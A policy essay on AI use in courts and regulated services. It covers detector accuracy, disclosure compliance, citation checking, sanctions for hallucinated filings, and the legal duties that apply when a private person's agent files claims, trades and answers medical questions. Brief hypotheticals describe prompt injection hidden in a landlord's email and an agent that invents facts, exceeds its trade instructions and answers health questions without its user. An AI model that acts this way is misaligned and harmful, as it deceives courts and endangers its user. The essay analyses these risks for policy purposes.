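The best commercial detectors are now accurate on text that AI wrote from start to finish. In Jabarian and Imas's 2025 audit of four detectors, summarised in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), open systems mistook up to 78% of human text for AI text. Pangram was the only commercial detector that still worked when allowed to misjudge no more than 0.5% of human texts. Shah and Levy, who used Pangram on federal complaints, put the share of AI text it misses at between 0.5% and 3.8%. In another test, reported in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero, another detector, both correctly sorted 200 human texts and 200 AI texts.

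Even good detectors disagree on real documents, though. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated, and GPTZero classified 108 of them as human-written.

Even a small error rate can also produce many wrong flags when a court receives a lot of papers. Suppose a court system receives 40,000 complaints in a year, of which AI wrote 18% and humans wrote the other 32,800. At one error in 800, the rate in Shah and Levy's check of complaints from before 2023, the detector would wrongly flag about 41 people. But that rate is uncertain because it rests on a single error. The true rate could be about 0.7%, which would mean about 230 wrong flags.

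If the detector caught nearly all of the 7,200 AI complaints, those 230 would be only about 3% of its flags. But if only 1% of the 40,000 complaints used AI, an error rate of 0.7% would make about four in ten flags wrong. A judge who treats every flag as equally reliable will therefore be unfair to groups of filers who seldom use AI. The 800 complaints also included too few from people without lawyers, so the error rate for that group could be different.

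A bigger problem for courts is that disclosure rules usually cover partial use, such as a tenant's own letter with two paragraphs by ChatGPT. Detectors are much worse at identifying this. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) tested detectors on applications submitted to an American master's programme before ChatGPT was released. Pangram wrongly labelled at least one essay as AI-written for 0.3% of applicants, and GPTZero did so for 0.8%. Including Pangram's "mixed" label, which covers partial use, raised its figure to between 6% and 12%, depending on the year.

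A judge's own sense of whether a text is AI-written isn't a good substitute. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate 100 essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. When the officers leaned towards calling an essay AI-written, their judgment matched GPTZero's label about 68% of the time. Practice seems to help. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a study in which five people who used language models every day made one error on 300 articles, but few courts could find such people to check filings.

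### Writers whom detectors get wrong

The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran essays from an English test for non-native speakers through seven detectors. The detectors wrongly labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) explains that the misjudged essays used more predictable wording, which the detectors treated as a sign of AI. The detectors flagged fewer of the essays after the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary sound more native, so an honest immigrant could have avoided suspicion by using AI.

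Newer results depend on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic papers that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The detectors' false-positive rates ranged from zero to 100%. Professional human editing raised the rate for one detector from 25% to 32% and lowered it for another from 17% to 8%, although the writers and the content stayed the same. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the papers, but the spread is too wide for that to matter much. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than American ones.

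The evidence about autistic writers is weaker. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tested a detector on Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums as AI-generated, compared with 1.5% of posts from general forums. However, the detector dates from 2019, and the researchers couldn't confirm which writers were autistic.

No study seems to have tested detectors on court papers by self-represented people who learned English as adults. Until someone does, a court that uses a detector should treat a flag as a reason to ask a question. Detectors are better suited to estimating how common AI text is without accusing anybody, as Shah and Levy did.

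### Whether people obey disclosure rules

Nobody appears to have measured how many filers obey court disclosure rules. The nearest comparison is academic publishing, where many journals require authors to disclose AI use and researchers have compared the disclosures with signs of AI in the papers.

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had AI policies, nearly all of which required disclosure. But only 76 of the 75,172 papers it examined from 2023 onwards disclosed AI help with writing. In early 2025, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. AI text also spread just as fast in journals with policies as in those without. Some of the policies were new, and the method can't distinguish a sentence AI polished from one it generated, so not every paper that left out a disclosure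 broke a rule.

A study of one medical journal with a disclosure policy supports the same conclusion. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran 7,251 articles from JAMA Network Open through a detector, which flagged 195. Only six of those disclosed AI use. Some flags were surely wrong, since the detector had flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before AI tools became popular. Even if it made mistakes at that rate throughout, about 35 of the flags would be right, and six disclosures out of 35 is only 17%.

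Computer scientists disclose much more. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosures in 40% of the papers accepted at one 2025 conference and 64% of those submitted to another for 2026. Nobody knows how many of the other researchers used AI, so these aren't compliance rates. Still, they show that disclosure can become normal in a profession that doesn't find AI embarrassing. The disclosures were often unhelpful, though. They mostly reported polishing text and editing code, which researchers thought mattered less, and most left out a statement that the authors took responsibility for the AI-assisted work.

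The admissions study is closer to the case of a court certificate because, from 2023, every applicant signed a statement that they had not used generative AI. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. The programme had not been screening essays for AI or systematically punishing its use, so this result shows roughly how well a signed statement works without enforcement. Applicants also had a reason to hide their AI use. In the two previous years, each AI-written essay had lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, and officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written.

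Lawyers probably disclose AI use more often than journal authors do, since they can lose their licence for making a false statement to a judge and an opponent is looking for mistakes. Self-represented litigants may disclose no more often than the applicants, since many don't know about the rule or fear that disclosure will count against them.

### Checking what a paper claims

A court can check whether cited cases exist even if it can't tell whether a chatbot or a careless lawyer supplied them. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson divide citation errors into five types and test how well AI can catch each one. For their underlying paper, *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), they planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs that predate ChatGPT. GPT-5 performed best, working as an agent that could search legal databases and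 the web.

| Error | What a checker needs | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A database lookup | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | A database lookup | 97.1% |
| The case doesn't support the point | The text of the opinion | 84.0% |
| The quotation is inaccurate | The text of the opinion | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbering | 18.2% |

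OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, so current models probably do better, except perhaps on page numbers. The agent had trouble with page numbers because free databases often omit the official numbering. It also found more than ten typing errors that human lawyers had made years earlier, such as "216" for "276" in a law report's volume number. So a citation that cannot be found is not always invented, and a court should give the filer a chance to explain.

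Filers can check for free whether a cited case exists. According to Hicks (2026), *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, the nonprofit Free Law Project has a public lookup page and a service for developers that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection. The collection is incomplete, so a missing case may still be real. A judge can settle the matter by asking for a copy of the opinion, which anyone who has read it can easily supply. Liu and colleagues recommend free public access to all opinions, and point to Canada, where a free national database makes it reasonable to expect even people without lawyers to check that a case exists.

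They also suggest that courts screen documents automatically at or before filing. This would catch the tenant's invented case without anyone having to ask whether she used ChatGPT, and before a judge or her landlord's lawyer spent time on it. She could then correct it without a penalty.

Checking becomes harder as models stop making the most obvious mistakes. Calvert (2026) notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that AI tools also produce false claims and quotations that are hard to detect. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or gave up points the client didn't need to concede. Someone who checks only that a cited case exists will not learn that it has been set aside.

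False facts are even harder to check. Some are about court decisions, such as the length of a sentence or the date of a motion, and can be compared with the decision itself. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) uses invented details of this kind to test AI checkers. But if a chatbot adds to a tenant's complaint that she reported the broken boiler on 3 March, no database will show whether she did. Courts still test such claims through sworn statements, documents and cross-examination. A medical board or securities regulator reading a complaint has no opposing party at that stage to dispute it, so its staff must investigate to find out which details are false.

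### What Charlotin's database counts

The fullest record of what happens when courts find such errors is a public database by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. It had 2,334 cases from around the world by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

The most recent full split between lawyers and self-represented litigants covers the United States. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the file on 12 October and counted 1,492 American entries. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587, while about 20 entries listed neither. Lawyers produced about 39% of the known American cases, even though they have training and usually a paid database. The number produced by lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

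The database counts only court decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, apart from a few where the AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it doesn't track all fake citations or all AI use in court filings. The tenant's fifth case won't appear if the landlord's lawyer never looks it up, or if the judge notices the fake and ignores it. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reported that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

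The entries also contain some errors. A researcher for Stanford CIS (2025), the university's Center for Internet and Society, removed three of 117 entries on American lawyers because two involved self-represented people and one was a duplicate. That error rate is tolerable for a project of this size. A bigger problem is that the number of people who filed AI-assisted papers is unknown, so these counts can't be turned into a rate.

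### How courts punish invented citations

Courts usually let self-represented litigants off with a warning. In *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone* (2024), a man without a lawyer filed a brief that cited eight invented cases in the Colorado Court of Appeals. He admitted relying on AI and not inspecting the result. The court imposed no sanction but warned that it might punish later offenders.

In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a self-represented man filed a brief in the Missouri Court of Appeals in which only two of the 24 case citations were genuine. The court dismissed his appeal and, because it was frivolous, ordered him to pay $10,000 towards the other side's legal costs.

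Such orders are rare. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* found that at least 24 of the several hundred self-represented Americans in the database had received monetary sanctions since mid-2023. The largest was more than $66,000. Charlotin told Bloomberg Law that invented material is often only one of many factors in these rulings, and that many of the litigants were also vexatious, meaning they sued repeatedly or abusively. The $66,000 sanction is therefore a poor guide to what a first-time filer risks for one bad citation. New York's judges have also avoided large fines for people without lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026).

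Lawyers face greater penalties. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counted 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a monetary figure. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, though these sums include both fines and the other side's legal fees. For a busy lawyer, $3,000 may be less than the value of the time saved by skipping the checks for a year, but a suspension is much harder to treat as a business expense. Colorado suspended a lawyer named Crabill for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. He had found the fake cases in his filing before a hearing, said nothing, and then falsely blamed an intern.

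Several courts have tied the penalty to how honest people were once their errors were discovered. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said the penalties might have been lighter if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief. This policy is sensible because a prompt confession saves others the work of tracing the error. It also gets courts some of the information that a disclosure rule is meant to collect, but only from people whose papers contained errors.

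### Whether sanctions reduce repeats

No study appears to have tracked whether people repeat their mistakes after a sanction. A useful study would compare lawyers whom judges fined with those they only warned for similar mistakes. The database is organized by case, so someone would first have to match lawyers' names across cases.

Judges have sounded discouraged. Liu and colleagues quote a federal court in Indiana, which wrote in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". A year later the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian* that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. Their case shows that getting caught doesn't always teach people to check, though one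 example can't establish how often people reoffend.

The newest figures are more encouraging. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Late additions will shrink this fall. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must be from earlier quarters. Even so, more than halfway through the fourth quarter, the count was less than a third of the third quarter's, and late additions may not close that gap.

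Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the fall. If that is right, the fall is weak evidence about the effect of sanctions. But Liu and colleagues found that progress in free versions of ChatGPT had been uneven, and that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its legal citations, significantly more than some earlier models. That test is now old, and free users have newer models. Fear of sanctions may have helped as well, particularly among lawyers, who read about other lawyers being sanctioned. Judges may also have tired of writing about fake cases, which would lower the count without any change in behaviour.

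Sanctions are especially unlikely to deter people without lawyers, since most of Cohen-Sasson's AI-flagged complaints came from apparent first-time filers. Someone who sues only once has probably never heard of *Kruse* and will have no later case in which to apply what a sanction taught her.

### Rules that work when nobody can see the AI

Institutions can check on their own staff and licensees. A court could log what its clerks type into the private chatbot it provides. FINRA can examine a brokerage firm's procedures and records. A medical board usually acts on a complaint, but it can then ask for the patient's chart, where the doctor should have recorded how she used an AI tool's output.

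These powers cover only the systems that keep the records. A clerk or broker who uses a chatbot on a personal phone is almost as hard to detect as a litigant who uses one at home, and the SEC's cases over WhatsApp messages show how readily people move business to channels their firms don't monitor. Monitoring also has to be someone's job, and New York's policy for court staff doesn't assign it to anyone.

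| Rule | What someone must show | If the AI use is invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI | The person used it | Fails, unless the person admits it or leaves a trace |
| Disclosure rule | The person used it and didn't say so | Fails in the same way |
| Ban on uploading confidential material | Where the material went | Mostly fails for outsiders; logs help on an institution's own systems |
| Certification rule | The content is false, or nobody checked it | Works once an error comes to light |
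| Duty to cite only real cases | The case doesn't exist | Works |
| Firm's duty to supervise and keep records | Procedures or records are missing or inadequate | Works within the firm's own systems |
| Limit on pages or applications | The number submitted | Works |

Rules that fail in this table can still guide people who want to comply, but they put the burden on those people. A careful tenant who fills in the form invites a closer look at her brief, while a careless one who says nothing is usually not caught. Confidentiality rules are still worth keeping because no later check can undo a leak. A judge can also sometimes enforce them, as in the *Tillman* case in Kansas, where nobody disputed that an agent was used.

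Courts can also apply AI-specific rules only to people they already have reason to watch. According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring an AI certificate from everyone and decided against it. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit required certification only from the offending law firm, for two years.

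## Which duties reach an AI agent acting for a private person

Courts watch lawyers who have already cited fake cases, and regulators examine the firms they license, but nobody has a comparable reason to watch a private person who uses an AI agent for errands at home. Suppose Ruth asks one agent to file a small claim against her former landlord, who kept her $1,200 deposit, to buy $500 of an index fund, and to renew her prescription for blood pressure tablets. She connects it to her email, brokerage account and clinic's patient portal, then goes to work.

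A court, a securities regulator and a medical board each have authority over part of this, but none of them licenses Ruth or can discipline software. The duties that apply are mostly older ones, and they fall on the people around the agent.

### Whose act it is

Software is not a legal person, so it can't own property, owe money or hold a licence. When Ruth's agent does something with legal effect, the law has to attribute the act to somebody, usually whoever put the software to use.

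Long before chatbots, American states settled whether software could form a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to records without review by a person. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, that state's version of the key provision, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. It also allows a person to form a contract with an electronic agent, for instance by clicking a button she knows will complete a purchase.

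Section 9 of the model law attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. The official comments explain that a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent, which the comments call a tool. In one of their examples, a computer sends a purchase order in its owner's name when stock runs low, and the law attributes the order to the owner as if the owner had typed it.

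The Act doesn't cover most of the Uniform Commercial Code, including the article on investment securities, so Ruth's agreement with her broker will probably matter more than the Act for the index fund. The Act also lets government offices decide which electronic filings to accept, so a court doesn't have to accept a claim filed by a program.

Attributing an AI agent's actions to its user is a good rule for ordinary errands. A shop that receives an order can't tell whether a person or a program sent it, and shouldn't have to find out. If buyers could disown any purchase by blaming their software, sellers would soon refuse to deal with agents.

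### When the agent exceeds its instructions

The rule gets harder to apply if the agent buys $5,000 of the fund instead of $500. With a human assistant, whether Ruth was bound by the purchase would depend on what she had authorised and what the broker had reason to believe. If she were not bound, the broker could often recover its loss from the assistant. An AI agent has no money, so either Ruth or the broker bears the loss unless one of them has a claim against the provider.

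The logic of the 1999 Act suggests that Ruth should answer for her agent, but its drafters had simpler programs in mind. Their comments assume that an electronic agent works "within the technical strictures of its preset programming", although they foresee programs that learn and leave courts to adapt. The comments also explain that section 9 prevents records from being attributed to a machine instead of "the person operating or programing the machine". In the example of the reordering computer, the same business operated and programmed the machine. Ruth operates her agent, but a company that doesn't know about her landlord built it, and the comments don't say whether the operator or the programmer should answer when the two are not the same.

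Even if the Act covered Ruth's order, its rule on undoing errors would not cover a mistake by her own agent. Section 10 lets an individual undo her own mistake in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, return what she received and have had no benefit from it. That would protect Ruth if she mistyped a quantity on an automated shopping site. The comments leave errors by her own agent to any security procedure the parties had agreed on, and otherwise to the general law of mistake. Under that law, her best argument would be that the broker had reason to know something was wrong, but a $5,000 order is not unusual enough to give a broker much reason for suspicion.

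Ruth's position would be different if someone tampered with her agent. For example, the landlord's reply to the claim could contain hidden text that instructs any AI reading it to withdraw the case. If her agent obeyed, she would have a good argument that the withdrawal wasn't her act, because under the comments a person can contest attribution with evidence of forgery or hacking. But she would have to prove the tampering, probably from logs that the provider holds.

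Attributing an act to Ruth also doesn't attribute a state of mind to her. Under the comments, the intention needed for a contract is found in how the machine was programmed and used. That works for a purchase, but perjury generally requires that a person knew her statement was false, and securities fraud requires intent or something close to it. A prosecutor would struggle to show either if the agent invented the false statement and Ruth never read it. Careless delegation can therefore protect her from some of the most serious duties, which creates a bad incentive.

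### The small claim

The agent fills in the court's form, attaches the lease and adds that Ruth demanded her deposit in writing on 14 June, though she never made a written demand. Ruth is the plaintiff, so the court will hold her responsible for what she files. In New York, Part 161 would make her vouch for the filing by signing it. General rules against false statements and frivolous claims have a similar effect elsewhere.

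If the agent typed Ruth's name and pressed the button, she may not have signed at all. Under the 1999 Act, something counts as an electronic signature only if a person executes or adopts it with the intent to sign. Ruth told the agent to file the claim, so a court would probably find that she adopted the signature. But she still hasn't read the claim. A signature rule works by giving the signer a reason to check the document, and Ruth left the signing to the agent whose work needed checking.

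An oath is harder to delegate. The Act allows sworn statements in electronic form but still requires, among other things, an authorised official to administer the oath. In the comments' example, the official is with the signer when she swears. If the small claims form needs an oath of that kind, Ruth has to appear and will probably look at the form first. The hearing is another safeguard, because courts don't let software argue cases. A judge can ask Ruth about 14 June, and the landlord can deny receiving anything.

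The court's staff rules bind the clerk who handles the claim. The agent's provider has signed nothing and isn't a party. A state might argue that an agent practises law without a licence when it chooses and drafts a legal claim. The defendant would have to be the provider, and it is uncertain whether helping a user with her own form would count as practising law.

### The trade

Retail brokers began opening their systems to customers' own agents in 2026. According to Kirui (2026), in *eToro Lets Investors Delegate Trades to AI Agents*, eToro started rolling out Agent Portfolios in March. The customer creates a separate portfolio inside her account and puts in at least $200, as eToro's *For the First Time, You Can Let Your AI Agent Trade* explains. She then gives her agent a digital key that works only for that portfolio. The agent can open and close positions and check balances. In one early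 test, a developer's agent moved a $1,000 portfolio into defensive investments when an index of expected market volatility rose above 25, and back into shares when the index fell below 20.

Even a customer who isn't a developer can paste in a prompt that tells her agent to install eToro's instructions. The agent then asks her for the portfolio's name, the amount and the strategy. eToro's *AI-managed portfolios with token delegation* describes the agent's permissions as explicit and revocable.

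Robinhood (2026) launched a similar service in the United States on 27 May. Ruth would open a separate account, fund it, and receive an alert whenever the agent traded. She could disconnect the agent with one button. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the agent's initial tools, which let it look up accounts and prices, simulate an order and receive warnings, and place or cancel orders for shares. None of the listed tools let it withdraw money.

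A separate account limits what the agent can spend but not what it can read. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances and order history. If Ruth keeps her retirement savings at Robinhood, letting an agent invest $500 also exposes the details of those savings. The data then passes to the AI provider and comes under that company's terms.

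| | eToro | Robinhood |
|---|---|---|
| Money the agent can use | A separate portfolio, from $200 | A separately funded account |
| Approval of each trade | Not required | On by default, but the customer can let the agent trade without asking |
| Firm's supervision of the agent | None | None |
| Who bears trading losses | The customer | The customer |

The approval setting matters most for Ruth's $5,000 mistake. At launch, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". Its later product page, *Put institutional power to work*, describes approvals as on by default. With approvals on, Ruth would see the wrong amount and could stop the order. Neither firm appears to have published how many customers leave approvals on, and people who use an agent to save time have a reason to turn them off.

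The firms accept very little responsibility. In its risk disclosure, eToro (2026) tells customers that every trade in their account counts as theirs, including those an agent makes. It doesn't supervise strategies or apply default risk limits, and it warns that no automatic circuit breaker will stop an agent caught in a loop. Customers who trade with borrowed money can lose more than the sum they set aside. eToro adds that no compensation scheme or ombudsman in any jurisdiction covers losses from an agent's activity. Robinhood says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" customers' agents.

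These disclaimers probably have less legal effect than they appear to, because a contract can shift losses from a broker to Ruth but can't cancel the broker's duties to its regulator. eToro's terms of use (2026) tie these tools to the general terms of the regulated company that holds the customer's account. Robinhood's brokerage is still a registered broker-dealer, so it has to handle her order properly and keep its records. But it made no recommendation, so Regulation Best Interest doesn't require it to ask whether the fund suits her.

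Robinhood's launch statement is also hard to reconcile with its disclaimer. Robinhood says that if a trade looks wrong, its support staff can review exactly what the customer asked the agent to do and what the agent did. Ruth would need that evidence to show that she had said $500. A firm that can reconstruct the instruction may also find it hard to maintain that it has no responsibility for the agent.

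The distinction is even less clear for the agents that the product page now offers, which customers set up inside Robinhood itself. The customer picks a model, and the agent comes ready to scan the market and trade. FINRA holds firms responsible for the AI tools they use, including those they buy from other companies. It might well treat an agent that the broker supplies nearly complete differently from one Ruth brought from elsewhere, even though the disclaimer calls both third-party.

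Ruth has to obey the statutes against fraud and market manipulation, but an ordinary $500 purchase is unlikely to violate them. The provider's duties are the least clear, because by mid-August the SEC had not publicly said when an agent's developer must register.

Other brokers let agents do less. *Talk to Your Portfolio* (Praissman, 2026) describes settings at Interactive Brokers that let clients choose whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can fetch their balances, orders and positions. An agent that can only read Ruth's account can give her bad advice or leak her data, but she has to place the order herself.

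Agents can also pay for things. Robinhood offers a virtual credit card for agents, with a spending limit and optional approval of each purchase. Ruth's agent might use one to pay the court's filing fee. When the card came out, Fortune (2026) noted that the industry still had to work out who is responsible for failed and fraudulent transactions.

### The prescription

The clinic asks through its portal whether Ruth has had any dizziness since her last visit. She nearly fainted last week, but her agent searches her email, finds no mention of it and answers no.

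Ruth's doctor has to meet the standard of care, and the pharmacist who dispenses the tablets has professional duties. A medical board could discipline a doctor who renewed the prescription without asking anything. A doctor who asked a sensible question and got a plausible answer from Ruth's agent has probably done enough, unless something in the chart should have prompted a call. The board has no power over Ruth or the company that built her agent, and Ruth bears the medical risk even though she never saw the question.

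The clinic could ask patients to answer health questions themselves, but it would have trouble telling whether they had, because the agent logs in as Ruth. An identity check at the start of a session shows that she was present then, but it doesn't show who answered the questions that followed. In Utah's pilot, an AI also asks the questions, so two programs could discuss Ruth's health without her taking part. Section 14 would allow the programs to form a contract, but it doesn't address whether the tablets are still safe for her.

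The patient's records also lose some protection. American health privacy law mainly binds doctors, insurers and the companies that work for them, and it generally doesn't cover records once they move into an app she has chosen herself.

| Job | Who has a duty | What the duty is | Who falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claim | Ruth | To answer for what she files, and to tell the truth under oath | The provider |
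| Trade | Ruth | Not to commit fraud or manipulate the market | The provider, unless its service needs registration |
| Trade | The broker | To handle and record the order properly | The broker, as to whether the trade was wise |
| Prescription | The doctor and the pharmacist | To use professional care | Ruth and the provider |

### The Mills Review

The United Kingdom has studied the financial part of this problem more closely than the United States has. The board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, how AI might change consumer finance by 2030. The result was Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, published in July. It describes five roles that a person can have as AI takes over more of the work:

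- An operator uses AI as a tool, for example to summarise the terms of an account.
- A collaborator plans and acts together with the AI, as when they compare savings products.
- A consultant gives guidance while the AI leads, for example by stating preferences for a plan to switch accounts.
- An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared, such as a transfer.
- An observer sets limits in advance and monitors what the AI does within them.

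Ruth is an approver if she leaves trade approvals on and an observer if she turns them off. The account, broker and fund are the same either way, but a dispute would be about different things. The broker can point to the moment she approved the $5,000 order if approvals were on, but otherwise the argument is about whether a general instruction given on Monday covered a purchase on Thursday. Mills expects questions of consent, accountability and redress to become harder towards the observer's end of the range, as they do here.

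In a survey of 5,026 British adults commissioned by the review, 36% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that reviews their accounts and makes recommendations. That fell to 30% for one that acts but asks permission each time, and to 20% for one that acts by itself on preset instructions or goals. More people thought the recommending AI would reduce their mistakes than increase them, by 20 percentage points, while more thought the autonomous one would increase their mistakes than reduce them, by 13 points.

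The 20% figure shows that people like Ruth are already more than isolated cases, but it is a poor forecast of demand. Respondents were reacting to a description, and only 13% of adults were willing to give AI tools real-time access to their financial information, which an agent managing their money would probably need. Some who liked the idea evidently hadn't thought about what it involves.

About 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. A customer who gets bad advice from an authorised British firm can usually complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but that route doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots. Only about two in five people correctly identified how much protection they had. One focus group member asked whether he would be covered if an AI cost him "loads of money", or whether he had "signed this secret waiver", and eToro's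 terms come close to such a waiver.

Mills thinks the existing British framework is sound overall and warns against rushing to write rules. But the first of the review's seven recommendations is to "secure and adapt" the regulatory perimeter. British law regulates particular activities, such as advising on investments, so a general-purpose tool can influence millions of financial decisions without clearly carrying on a regulated activity. Most regulated firms that responded on this point complained that the rules put them at a disadvantage. The complaint is fair, although the firms have a commercial interest in making it.

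Lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright read the Mills Review as asking the FCA to consider an urgent review of the regulatory perimeter, but not as proposing an immediate crackdown on big technology companies. International Adviser quotes them in *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*.

### What the FCA has done since

The FCA partly answered this question on 24 November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, some agent products may need authorisation when they launch, and others may come to need it as they change. The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions rather than only provide information. It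 is already talking to companies that want to offer personal agents to British consumers, and it recently joined other British regulators in a statement on such agents.

*UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports the FCA's warning that a company can't avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a provider. Licensed firms can't pass their duties to the software, because the business and its senior managers remain responsible, according to *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026). *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA has also given firms examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

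This goes further than anything the SEC has said about customers' agents. If Ruth lived in Leeds and a technology company offered her an agent that picked and bought funds, the company would at least know to ask whether it needed a licence. eToro said in March that its agent feature is not subject to any financial regulator's oversight. A firm telling British customers the same today ought to check that statement against the November page.

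However, guidance can only explain where the perimeter is, and changing it would take legislation. Authorisation applies to businesses, but Mills expects more consumers to build their own agents. If Ruth built hers from free software to manage her own savings, there would probably be no business for the FCA to authorise.

### Two boundaries in the EU AI Act

Where sectoral rules don't apply to Ruth, the European Union's general law on AI mostly doesn't either, because of two of its definitions.

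The Act puts many of its duties on "deployers", meaning people or bodies that use an AI system under their own authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity". If Ruth lived in Lyon and used an agent to sue over her own deposit, she would not be a deployer. If she were a freelance translator and used the same agent to pursue an unpaid invoice, she probably would be, even though the court might receive nearly identical forms in the two cases.

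The other boundary is in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which carry the heaviest duties. The entry on justice covers systems intended for use by or on behalf of a judicial authority to help it research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, as well as systems intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution. A tool that summarises Ruth's claim for the judge and suggests a ruling could fall under this entry. The agent that wrote the claim does not, and neither does an agent that the landlord's company uses to answer the claim, although the company would be a deployer.

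The legislation reflects the argument for binding the institution first. The duties on such high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The delay affects courts and their suppliers, but not Ruth.

Her exemption doesn't cover the company that built the agent. Providers must, for example, design systems that deal directly with people to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If the agent phoned the clinic, the receptionist would be entitled to know that an AI was calling. This duty fits a phone call much better than a web form, because no person is there to be told when the agent fills in the form.

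### What the three jobs leave uncovered

Nobody except Ruth has to compare what the agent did with what she asked for. The court receives a form, the broker receives an order and the clinic receives a set of answers, and each looks normal. Existing duties help when they bring a person back into the process before the damage is done. The hearing does this for the invented letter, and a doctor who calls about the dizziness does it for the tablets. The broker's approval screen would do it for the $5,000 order, but the screen is only a product feature, and Ruth can switch it off.

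Ruth may also be the only person who knows that an agent was involved. Robinhood and eToro can tell, because the agent has its own account or key. Courts and clinics usually can't, because the agent uses Ruth's login on their portals. A clinic that wanted to ask an agent more questions than it asks a patient would not know when to do so.

Another gap arises only because one agent does all three jobs. It can read Ruth's medical messages, her brokerage balances and her dispute with the landlord, and it may use information from one job in another. For example, it might mention her blood pressure in a public court filing to make her claim more sympathetic. No one would have broken the rules that apply to them, because the court's confidentiality policy binds its clerks but not Ruth, and the clinic released the information to her own login.

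The landlord could also hide instructions in the email for the agent to sell Ruth's investments, not just to drop her case. If Ruth could trace the sale to the email, the landlord would risk prosecution or a lawsuit. The separate trading account would limit the damage, though it was not designed to protect her from the landlord.

Courts can close some of this gap in individual cases. In *Tillman*, the protective order made the user responsible for knowing what the agent could open, whether or not he had uploaded anything. That reasoning protects an opponent's secrets once a judge has made an order, but small claims courts seldom make such orders, and nobody would think to ask for one to protect Ruth from her own agent.

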